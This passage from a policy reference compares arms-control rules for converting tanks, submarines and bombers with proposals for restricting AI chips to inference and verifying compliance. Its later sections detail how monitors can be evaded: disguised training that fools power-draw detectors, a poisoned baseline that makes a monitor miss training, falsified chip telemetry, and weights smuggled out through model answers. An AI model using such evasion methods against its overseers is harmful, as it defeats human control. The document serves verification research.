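START I had a similar rule for the heavy trucks that carried and launched intercontinental missiles. Workers removed the launching equipment, cut off its mountings, and shortened the chassis behind the rear axle by at least 0.78 metres. The owner could keep the truck for uses consistent with the treaty, but nobody could attach anything that made the chassis longer. The CFE Treaty had no comparable rule against welding armour back onto a converted vehicle.

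New START, which replaced START I in 2011, allowed much lighter changes. The United States wanted to keep its submarines and bombers in military service while lowering its count of nuclear launchers. The navy sealed four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its Ohio-class ballistic missile submarines and removed some internal components, according to TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*. Cutting out a section of hull would have been impractical because the other 20 tubes still carried missiles.

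The air force also limited some of its B-52H bombers to conventional weapons. The defence news site Zona Militar reports that technicians removed the switch that let the crew enter a nuclear code, along with its wiring, and fitted a cover.

Russia objected that the United States could undo these changes. In February 2018, when the treaty's limits took effect, Russia complained that it could not confirm that 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 B-52Hs had become incapable of nuclear use. According to TWZ, Russian officials thought the modifications did not go far enough and doubted they could regularly check whether the Americans had reversed them.

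The United States replied that it had followed New START's conversion procedures, and that the tubes could no longer launch ballistic missiles and the bombers could no longer carry nuclear weapons. The treaty's wording supports this reply. It required a state to make a converted launcher or bomber incapable of nuclear use, but did not require the change to be permanent.

Later events confirmed Russia's technical point, at least for the bombers. Reversing their conversion would cost little. *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million* (Albon, 2024) gives a total that amounts to $150,000 per aircraft if it covers all 30 converted bombers in the active fleet. In December 2024, President Joe Biden signed a law authorising the air force to reconvert them once New START was no longer in force, according to the Nautilus Institute's *After New START*. The treaty expired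 on 5 February 2026, leaving American and Russian strategic weapons without a treaty limit for the first time since 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

The air force then announced that it was ready to make the whole B-52 fleet nuclear-capable if ordered to. At that point, 30 of its 76 B-52Hs were still limited to conventional weapons, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. The United States had therefore not restored these bombers while the treaty was in force, even though doing so would have taken little work. It is less clear how much work it would take to reopen the submarine tubes.

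New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, which could include converted launchers and bombers. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. For almost six years before the treaty expired, no Russian inspector could check that the switches were still missing.

### Comparing the time to reverse with the time to respond

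These treaties illustrate that a state can change equipment in a way that is slow and expensive to undo, so that others need to check it only rarely. It can instead make a cheap change that preserves most of the equipment's value, but others then have to keep checking for as long as the limit matters.

| Equipment | Change | Effort to undo it | Checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFE tank | Gun disabled, turret off, part of hull roof cut out | High | None after final conversion, beyond ordinary inspections |
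| CFE personnel carrier | Roof and upper armour cut away | Low to moderate | None after final conversion, beyond ordinary inspections |
| Chemical weapons plant | Specialised equipment and building features destroyed | Meant to match that for an ordinary civilian plant | At least ten years of inspections |
| START I submarine | All missile tubes cut out of the hull | Very high | Satellites |
| New START submarine tube | Tube sealed and some components removed | Uncertain | Inspections, which stopped in 2020 |
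| New START bomber | Code switch and wiring removed | Low | Inspections, which stopped in 2020 |

A simple test of whether an arrangement is safe is to compare how long a state would need to reverse the change with how long the others would need to notice and respond:

time to reverse > time to detect + time to respond

An estimate of how long it would take to reverse conversion should cover enough equipment to matter militarily, because one restored tank poses little threat. If a state has P workshops that can each restore r items a month, restoring N items would take about N / (P × r) months, plus any setup time.

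The T-62 contract gives a realistic rate. A plant that overhauls 800 tanks in three years completes about 22 a month, so it would need 13.5 months to overhaul 300, roughly the number in a Soviet tank division. Three such plants would need 4.5 months.

If other states inspected once a year and always recognised a restored tank, then in the worst case restoration would start just after a visit and they would discover it 12 months later. If they responded by leaving the treaty and rebuilding their own forces, they would have to wait about five more months before they could legally exceed their ceilings, because the CFE Treaty required 150 days' notice of withdrawal.

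| | One plant: 13.5 months to restore 300 tanks | Three plants: 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly checks: 12 + 5 = 17 months | Fails | Fails |
| Monthly checks: 1 + 5 = 6 months | Passes | Fails |

More frequent inspections can make up for a fairly quick reversal only up to a point. With three plants, even daily inspections would fail the test, because the response alone would take longer than restoring the tanks. The other parties would have to respond faster, limit the number of workshops, or insist on deeper cuts to the tanks. This calculation assumes that the tanks need only an overhaul. Tanks cut as the CFE Treaty required would have a better chance of passing, because replacing a turret and part of the hull would take longer.

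The cost of restoring converted equipment should be compared with the price of getting the same capability another way. A state would have little reason to rebuild a cut T-55 if it could buy a working one for $10,000, the price in the East German deal. But restoring a B-52 for about $150,000 is far cheaper than building a new nuclear bomber. Cost is also a weaker safeguard than time, because a state at war may pay for repairs that weren't worth the money in peacetime, as Russia did with its old engines.

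The test also has to account for inspections ending. Satellites might still reveal tanks leaving a depot, but they cannot show whether a bomber has a switch in its cockpit. A change that small could go undetected indefinitely once the inspectors leave.

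## What would have to be changed in an AI accelerator to limit it to civilian work

A tank's gun is a separate part, so workers can disable it and still have a vehicle that drives. An AI accelerator has no part that serves only forbidden work. Training and inference both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and they use the same circuits to do it, so destroying those circuits would make the chip useless for civilian work too.

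The bigger difference between training and inference is in how the chips communicate. To train a large model in a reasonable time, a developer runs many copies of it on different groups of chips and gives each copy different text. At every training step, each copy computes a gradient, a list of adjustments that would improve its parameters. The copies then exchange and average their gradients, which keeps their parameters identical. In inference, a copy can answer a user without any data from the other copies.

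The nearest equivalent of the gun is therefore the fast links between groups of chips and, more loosely, the nearest equivalent of the armour is memory. Cutting open a tank's hull made it hard to fit another turret, and reducing a chip's memory would make it harder to train a large model over slow links. These comparisons are this reference's own.

Neither change would make a chip civilian in the ordinary sense. Changes to the hardware might stop an owner from training large new models, but a chip that can only run finished models could still run them for a hospital or an army, just as a crane on a tank hull could lift loads for either.

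### The data exchanged in training and inference

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters and each number in its gradient takes two bytes. The gradient is then 140 gigabytes (GB), and each copy of the model must send and receive about that much at every training step. A fast data-centre link carries 400 gigabits, or 50 GB, per second, so the exchange takes 2.8 seconds. A 1-gigabit link, about as fast as a very good home internet connection, carries 0.125 GB per second and takes almost 19 minutes.

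A full training run repeats this exchange many times. If the model learns from 1.1 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) and processes 4 million in each step, training takes 275,000 steps.

| Link speed | One exchange | 275,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits per second | 2.8 seconds | 9 days |
| 1 gigabit per second | 19 minutes | 10 years |
| 1 megabyte (MB) per second | 39 hours | 1,200 years |

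In real systems, common averaging methods send up to twice as much data, but a server with eight fast links can divide the traffic among them.

Text output needs very little capacity by comparison. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) assumes that an accelerator running a large model produces at most about 10,000 tokens per second, of two bytes each. A server with eight accelerators would then send 0.16 MB per second, about 0.1 per cent of what a 1-gigabit link can carry. At that rate, the server would need ten days to send as much data as one copy of the 70-billion-parameter model exchanges in a single training step.

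Sarbakysh and Moskvin also measured the difference on two connected servers, each with two Nvidia A100 accelerators. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while text generation averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second, and video generation sent less because each clip took longer to compute.

They concluded that a hard limit of 1 MB per second would keep their training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. But the test used only four accelerators and small models. They estimated that a 72-chip system could produce 1.4 MB of text per second, so the limit would have to depend on the size of the system. The owner would also need an exception for loading models, because a 70-billion-parameter model would take 39 hours to load at 1 MB per second.

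### Capping the links between chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, five of which include limits on bandwidth or latency, the delay in sending data. The simplest version is to unplug the cables between racks or install a device that slows the traffic. This would block ordinary large-scale training but leave inference and small training runs possible. The owner could undo it within hours by reconnecting the cables or bypassing the device.

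In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed a more permanent version, the "fixed set". Each chip would exchange data at full speed with the other chips in its set, or pod, but only slowly with anything outside it (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). A pod of eight chips with 80 GB of memory each could easily run a 70-billion-parameter model, which takes up 140 GB.

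A fixed set of chips has to allow for repairs. Meta had about one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours when it trained Llama 3.1, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). At that rate, an owner of 100,000 chips would have 48 failures a day, and someone would have to authorise the replacements. Each authorisation would also be a chance to add a chip that did not belong in the set.

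O'Gara and colleagues describe an alternative, the "adjustable cap". Chips would check one another's cryptographic identities before exchanging data, and a trusted authority could change how many others each chip could connect to. This would make repairs easier, but an attacker who could imitate the authority could raise the cap. With either design, tampering with a few chips might be enough to defeat the limit, if those chips could pass averaged gradients between groups that were supposed to be separate.

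These limits do not yet exist inside chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates chip-level restrictions on networking as speculative and external limits on cluster size as achievable in the near term. It also reports a proposal from a US Commerce Department consultation to allow less than 1 GB per second outside an authorised pod. At 1 GB per second, the exchange in the example would take 140 seconds, which would hamper ordinary training but not the newer methods described below.

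In October 2022, the United States put a mild cap on link speed by restricting exports to China of chips that combined high processing performance with links of at least 600 GB per second. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 accelerator whose links to other chips in the same server ran at 400 GB per second instead of 900.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. According to its technical report of December 2024, the model had 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on all the chips. DeepSeek's engineers arranged the work so that chips kept computing while data was in transit, and limited how many servers each token had to reach. The United States had already dropped link speed as a criterion in October 2023, which brought the H800 under the controls.

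DeepSeek's success is strong evidence that halving link speed does not prevent the training of an advanced model. It is much weaker evidence about a severe cap, because the H800's links were still 3,200 times as fast as a 1-gigabit connection and Nvidia had left the network between servers at full speed.

### Training with infrequent communication

The problem with a severe cap is different: developers have found ways to train with far less communication. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each copy of the model trains alone for a number of steps, H, then shares the total change in its parameters. As *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains, this divides the number of exchanges by about H. It also somewhat reduces the model's quality, because the copies drift apart between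 exchanges and their average becomes less useful.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an early experiment in which copies of a model with 150 million parameters synchronised only once every 500 training steps. The model performed about as well as with ordinary training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that newer algorithms often reduce synchronisation by as much as a factor of 500.

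Later methods reduced communication demands further. Streaming DiLoCo sends the parameters in portions while the chips continue training. SparseLoCo, the method in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), also compresses each update. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) lets groups of chips continue when others fail, and it can combine different types of chip in one run. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reduces waiting by letting the copies stay slightly out of agreement. *LACCO* (November 2026) continued the work on overlapping communication with computation.

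The largest demonstration so far is *Covenant-72B* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter model that volunteers and others trained over ordinary internet connections on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Rahman reports that the run compressed updates by a factor of 146 with negligible loss of quality and that the chips spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing. The model matched Llama 2 70B, from 2023. The run used about one-eightieth of the computing power Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model, so it does not show that the method works at the frontier.

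Applied to the 70-billion-parameter example, these savings are enormous. With a step every 10 seconds, ordinary training sends 14 GB per second on average:

- With an exchange every 100 steps, the average falls to 140 MB per second.
- With 150-fold compression as well, it falls to about 0.93 MB per second, just below the limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggested.
- With 500 steps between exchanges and the same compression, it falls to 0.19 MB per second, close to the 0.16 MB that an eight-chip server might need for text.

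The last case would almost eliminate the difference in traffic between training and inference. It is also the least certain, because the 500-step experiment used a very small model, and using so many steps together with heavy compression might harm quality. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested DiLoCo with 500 steps on an 8-billion-parameter model. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the exchanges still came in bursts of 150 to 200 MB per second, far above their limit. They did not compress the updates or spread them out over time.

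Rahman estimated what slow connections would cost a developer who wanted to train a model with 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Rahman assumed that the developer had about two years to finish and could only use groups of chips with no more computing power than 16 H100s each.

| Bandwidth | Groups needed | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 16 | $12.9 million |
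| 100 megabits per second | 34 | $30.7 million |
| 30 megabits per second | 168 | $118.6 million |
| 10 megabits per second | 3,082 | $2.79 billion |

A limit of 1 MB per second is 8 megabits per second, slightly below the slowest speed in the table. On these figures it would be a serious obstacle, even though the traffic calculation suggests that a 70-billion-parameter model's traffic might fit within it. The simulator relies on experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters, so the steep rise in cost at the lowest speeds is uncertain. Rahman himself rejects bandwidth caps because hidden groups of chips could use ordinary internet connections. That objection does not apply to a cap built into the chip, as long as the cap cannot be defeated.

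The wider approach is also disputed. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, concludes that current prototypes for restricting chips to inference would probably be ineffective. Some useful training needs little communication. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point to reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the results, and to methods that adjust only a small fraction of the parameters. They did not test either.

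### Reducing memory or speed

Training needs much more memory than inference because the chips must store gradients and other running totals as well as the model. Rahman estimates that 16 H100s, which have 1,280 GB in total, could train a model of about 91 billion parameters, or about 14 bytes per parameter. At that rate, a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 980 GB for training but only 140 GB to run. A pod of eight H100s has 640 GB, so it could run the model but not train it alone.

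An owner could still divide the model among several pods, at a higher cost. Rahman calculates that limiting each unregistered group to 1,280 GB would require about five times as many groups for the same quality and raise the cost of a 10²⁵-operation run by about half. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* estimates that the cost would nearly double.

Reducing an accelerator's memory would be among the hardest changes to reverse, because manufacturers mount the main memory beside the processor in a single package, and an owner could not add more without specialised equipment. But it would also limit permitted work. DeepSeek's V3 needs about 670 GB just to store its parameters at one byte each, so the 640 GB pod that is too small to train a 70-billion-parameter model could not run V3 either.

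Slowing the memory could harm inference more than training. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an A100 running language models. They separated reading a prompt, which involves large batches of arithmetic, from generating the reply one token at a time. Slowing the main memory to an eighth of its speed cut text generation by 68 per cent. Shrinking the cache, a small store of data on the chip, to an eighth of its size cut prompt reading by up to 80 per cent but barely affected generation.

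Ma and Forzani did not simulate training, but training, like prompt reading, uses large batches, so a smaller cache might slow it while preserving much of the chip's text-generation speed. Even if training speed fell by 80 per cent, the work would only take five times as long, and an owner with five times as many chips could make up the difference.

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with later US export controls, giving it about 15 per cent of the H100's peak arithmetic speed but ample memory. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* reports that the H20's peak output is 20 per cent higher than the H100's in some inference work. A manufacturer can therefore make a chip that is poor at training and good at inference, although an owner could still train on H20s by using more of them.

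### Locked firmware and expiring licences

Firmware is the low-level code that controls a chip. Chips with a feature called Secure Boot run only firmware that the manufacturer has cryptographically signed, and some also prevent a return to older versions. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain how a manufacturer could use these features to add rules that an owner could not simply delete.

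The strictest rule would allow only approved programs, such as a particular inference system, and would block even harmless ones like weather simulation until someone approved the code. A looser rule could permit any program but cap the links. Both rules would leave the chip itself undamaged, so a successful attack on the firmware would restore its full abilities. According to Petrie and Aarne, Secure Boot is not completely resistant to attackers with physical access.

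A licensed chip stops working properly unless an authority keeps renewing its permission. Under RAND's "offline licensing" scheme, which Ansari describes, a chip would fall to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence ran out. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimates that a firmware update could add licensing to some existing chips within a year. Those chips would need signed firmware, protection against reinstalling older versions, and secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Physical attacks might still work, but they could require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

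The US think tank CNAS (2024) notes that companies already use similar licences for some commercial hardware, but says the technology needs hardening before anyone can rely on it against determined opponents.

A licence can run for a fixed time or, as in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for a fixed number of operations. Neither limits the kind of work the chip does. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second, so at 40 per cent of that speed it would perform about 10²¹ in a month. Ten thousand one-month licences issued for inference would allow enough operations for a training run of 10²⁵. Before renewing the licences, the authority would need other evidence of what the chips were doing.

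Licences also give the issuing authority power over another country's data centres. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement and reports proposals to require the consent of several governments. Conversion under the CFE Treaty gave no country this kind of power, because nobody could disable a converted bulldozer from abroad.

Nvidia has already tried to restrict one use of a chip without restricting others. In February 2021 it released the RTX 3060 graphics card with a limit meant to halve its speed at mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, so that more cards would go to gamers. Nvidia said it protected the limit with a secure exchange between the chip, its firmware and its driver software.

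Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally undid the limit. It introduced a revised version on more cards that May. By August, miners had recovered about 70 per cent of full speed on the newer cards, and in May 2022, about a year after the revised version appeared, the mining company NiceHash announced that it had recovered all of it.

The miners had a strong financial motive and physical possession of the cards, as would an owner who wanted to evade a limit on AI training. But Nvidia was protecting a sales policy, so it had less reason to spend heavily on security than governments would under an arms control agreement. The case suggests that limits may be vulnerable if they depend on recognising a forbidden workload, but it does not prove that all firmware locks will fail.

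**Sealed enclosures.** Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would put each accelerator in a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that checks the chip's work against agreed rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the strongest version, in which tampering would erase the secret keys and blow microscopic fuses, leaving the accelerator permanently unusable. In normal use, the chip would keep its full abilities.

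### Existing chips and new ones

The table compares the main options. Its estimates of how hard each would be to undo are rough, because nobody has tested most of these designs against a state.

| Change | What it blocks | What remains usable | Effort to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cables removed or external limiter added | Ordinary large-scale training | Inference, small training runs | Low |
| Fixed set enforced by the chip | Ordinary training across sets | Full-speed work within a set | Potentially high, but a few altered chips might be enough |
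| Less memory | Training large models in one pod | Smaller models | High |
| Firmware that runs only approved code | All other programs | Approved programs | Uncertain, possibly low once a method is known |
| Expiring licence | Nearly all work after expiry | Any work until then | Similar to firmware, or higher if built into the circuits |
| Sealed guarantee processor | Whatever the agreed rules forbid | All other work | High if the self-destruct mechanism works |

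Workers could disable a T-55 of any age with a cutting torch, but most of the stronger changes to accelerators would have to be designed in before manufacture. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding guarantee processors to new chips and replacing older chips with them in frontier AI development would take 3.7 to 7.9 years.

For existing chips, the options are external limiters, firmware updates and retrofitted parts. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the network card, which handles traffic between servers, with one that enforces the rules. A retrofit would be quicker than building circuits into the chip itself, but easier to separate from the accelerator.

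Chips that escaped modification would also stay useful for longer than their age suggests. Decoupled DiLoCo can combine different types of chip, so an owner could add old, unrestricted accelerators to a training run on newer ones.

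## Checking that converted accelerators do only permitted work

An altered accelerator could still do some forbidden work, and its owner could reverse several of the alterations. Other states would therefore need a way to check an owner's claim that it runs only inference, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) points out. Researchers have tested several methods since 2025, mostly on single chips or small models.

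### What proposed agreements would do with existing chips

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also ban further training of existing models beyond 10²³ operations, but owners could keep running those models.

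Within 120 days, each state would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a shared facility and use them remotely. Inspectors would monitor the chips continuously and could limit their speed or links. If inspectors could not verify what a facility was doing, the owner would have to switch off its chips.

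Destruction plays a minor role in the draft. A broken or surplus chip would count as working until inspectors certified that its owner had destroyed it. Similarly, a disabled tank hull stayed in a state's annual reports until the state rebuilt or scrapped it.

Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 H100s because a cluster of that size would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations but two years to perform 10²⁴. In April 2026, MIRI published a follow-up on whether owners could evade the limit by linking several small clusters.

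Other proposals from 2026 are less complete. *AI breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests basing the limits on breakout time, which is how long a state would need to reach dangerous capabilities after abandoning the agreement. The idea comes from the Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, the post recommends two to three years. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

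*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for checking such rules: security features inside chips, devices that intercept network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A complete version of any one layer could in principle verify compliance on its own. States could start on the last three with little preparation, although their effectiveness is uncertain. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expected states to be able to get around the first three until much more research had been done.

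### Counting the chips and closing the site

Suppose a state has declared a data centre with 100,000 converted H100s, which may run only existing models. Inspectors would first compare the chips' serial numbers with the register, and a random sample would be enough. If the operator had secretly removed 1,000 chips and the inspectors checked 300 places at random, they would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one chip missing.

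This count does not cover undeclared sites. Scher and colleagues think states could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also acknowledges that checks on monitored chips cannot prevent forbidden work in small, secret data centres.

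Inspectors would then install tamper-proof cameras and make sure all data entering or leaving the site passed through points they could monitor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway designed for this purpose. It computes a hash of the traffic, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator stores the data. The inspectors can later pick a hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to them.

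The gateway also overwrites unused parts of each data packet and evens out the timing, because an operator could hide messages in either. Optical splitters give each side a copy of the signals, so neither has to trust the other's processors.

Cankaya and colleagues have not built a demonstration device, but they estimate that one would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single data-centre link can carry 100 gigabits per second. Other engineers have built devices that clean up traffic at the higher speed.

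The gateway would make it harder for an operator to get a secretly trained model out of the building, as long as the operator had no other channel, such as a hidden radio. It would not stop the operator from training the model inside.

### Looking for hidden training

Inspectors could look for secret training inside the site by measuring the chips' power use. At the end of each training step, the chips update the model's parameters, which produces a pattern in power use that inference does not.

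In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other workloads, and their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy.

They then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. They tested the detector on each disguise after it had learned from the other three, and it caught three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. The fourth disguise updated only a small fraction of the parameters and mixed the updates with ordinary inference. The detector caught it 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule that looked for a brief dip in power raised this to at least 98 per cent.

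A less demanding method uses the readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature, power and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected these once a second in 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Their detector was 98.2 per cent accurate and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work as training. It caught only 43 to 87 per cent of training when someone hiding it had studied an earlier version of the detector and used a disguise that the new version had not been trained on. The method also requires tamper-proof readings, because an operator who controls the software could report false ones.

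Both detectors had to learn what training looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the permitted work on one H200 and flagged anything that differed from it. His monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The test used a very small, 168-million-parameter model.

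The monitor's weak point is the original recording. When Kimpson added 18 short samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one form of disguised training. It also raised no alarms during permitted work, so inspectors would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

False alarms would be a serious problem at a large site. If each of the 100,000 chips raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get more than 11,000 an hour. They could investigate only patterns that appeared on many chips at once, which might let an operator hide training on a few. One alarm on one chip is too little evidence to predict the real rate, but the rate would have to be thousands of times lower than this for inspectors to follow up every alarm.

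### Re-running a sample of the declared work

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that a power meter alone cannot confirm that the declared computation took place. Inspectors could check by repeating some of the computation on computers they trust and comparing the results.

A language model normally chooses each token partly at random, but an operator can record the "seed" that determines the random choices for an inspector to reuse. Small rounding differences can still change the output. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 identical requests to one model produced 80 different answers, even with random choice turned off.

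The method allows for these differences. The inspector feeds the operator's whole answer into a trusted copy of the model and checks whether each token is the one the model would have produced with the same seed. In experiments, over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. The method also needed only 300 tokens of output to detect, almost without error, when an operator had compressed the model's parameters to four bits each. An operator might do this to free capacity for undeclared work. Smaller changes were harder to detect when the operator and inspector used different types of chip.

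This requires nothing extra from the operator. Checking also takes less computation than generating the text, because a model can process a finished answer three to five times as fast as it can write one. If inspectors checked 1 per cent of a site's output, they would need roughly 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of the computing capacity used to produce all of it.

Other researchers have reduced the rounding problem. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that one method of making outputs exactly repeatable initially slowed a model's output by about 61.5 per cent, and that engineers cut the slowdown to about 34 per cent. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) reproduced outputs exactly without using slower settings or identical chips, provided the operator had recorded enough detail about how the original work ran.

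Exact matching matters because an operator could hide data in small deviations. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) studied how someone might smuggle a model's parameters out of a data centre inside the model's ordinary answers. For a 30-billion-parameter model, their checks slowed this more than 200-fold, with a false-positive rate below 1 per cent. But Cankaya and colleagues calculate that in the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could still leak 40 megabits per second, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in under three days.

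**How many checks?** If a fraction p of the operator's records is false and inspectors check k records at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 3,200 checks, inspectors would have a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who had falsified one record in a thousand. The CFE Treaty's ten validation visits a year gave inspectors far less coverage.

However, secret work may leave no record to sample. If the operator declares enough work to occupy 90,000 of the 100,000 chips, every declared answer could be genuine while the other 10,000 chips train a model. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, those 10,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in 28 hours. Baker and colleagues therefore want inspectors to add up the declared work and compare it with the site's total capacity, using power meters and other sensors. They list this accounting among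 the unsolved technical problems.

Inspectors could also re-run permitted training. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes repeating 2,100 training steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using settings that slowed training by roughly 9 to 13 per cent. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a complete training run that anyone can repeat and check, although its core calculations were several times slower than usual. Mathematical proofs that a computation is correct would make repeating it unnecessary, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 2,646 seconds to produce a proof for each token.

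| Method | State of development | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Registers, cameras, resident inspectors | Usable now | Cannot find undeclared sites |
| Power probes | Tested on one type of chip | False alarms at large sites |
| Chips' own readings | Tested on nine types of chip | Operator could falsify them |
| Re-running inference | Working software for open models | Misses undeclared work |
| Re-running training | Tested on models of up to 14 billion parameters | Slows the original training |
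| Gateway that hashes all traffic | Designed and partly simulated | Hidden data in answers, other channels |
| Accounting for all computing capacity | Proposed | Estimates may be too imprecise |

### What counts as permitted work

Even perfect verification would only confirm that a site had followed the rules. An operator might obey an "inference only" rule and still help to build a more capable model.

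Reinforcement learning is a good example, because a model may have to generate many attempts for each one that the developer trains it on. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model generates 100 billion tokens and the developer trains it on the best 1 billion:

- Generation takes 2 × 70 billion × 100 billion = 1.4 × 10²² operations.
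- Training takes 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion = 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

About 97 per cent of the work is inference. At 2,000 tokens per second per chip, 1,000 of the converted H100s could do the inference in 14 hours. The selected text would take up only about 4 gigabytes, and the developer could send it through the gateway like any other output. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could then do the training in about seven hours. Inspectors who re-ran the inference would find that every answer was genuine.

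Whether this breaks the MIRI draft depends on whether generating the attempts counts towards the 10²² operations at which a run needs approval. The training alone is far below that limit, but training and generation together are above it. The draft defines reinforcement learning as training but leaves open whether that includes generating the attempts.

Inference can also contribute directly to AI research, when a model writes code, designs experiments or analyses results. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to make this a major concern. They also warned that if a model could automate much of AI research, an agreement would have to control inference as well as training. A year later, *AI breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause* argued that AI models were already significantly speeding up the development of their successors.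 If so, a rule that permits all inference on the best existing models is much weaker than it looked when MIRI wrote its draft.

Ansari is also concerned that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as AI methods change. Power measurements would then be less useful even for enforcing the simple rule.

**A list of purposes.** The alternative is to permit only named uses, as the CFE Treaty did for converted vehicles. An AI list might include medical transcription, translation and weather forecasting. But a general-purpose model can switch from translation to AI research between one request and the next with no change to the chip, whereas converting a bulldozer into a crane required a workshop.

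To enforce such a list, inspectors would have to examine what users asked for, or trust software to do so. Permitting specific models would be easier, because re-running the work can confirm which model produced an answer. A small model trained only to read X-rays would be little use for AI research, but a general-purpose model could do both. Inspectors might also restrict what a general model could do outside its chat window. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists cryptographic signatures on a model's use of other software among the most useful checks for an international agreement. These could show when a model had run code or started an experiment.

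Any list of permitted work would need frequent revision. Under the MIRI draft, a technical body would keep a list of approved training methods and could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The United States and China would each have a veto. The head of the technical body could tighten the operation limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it.

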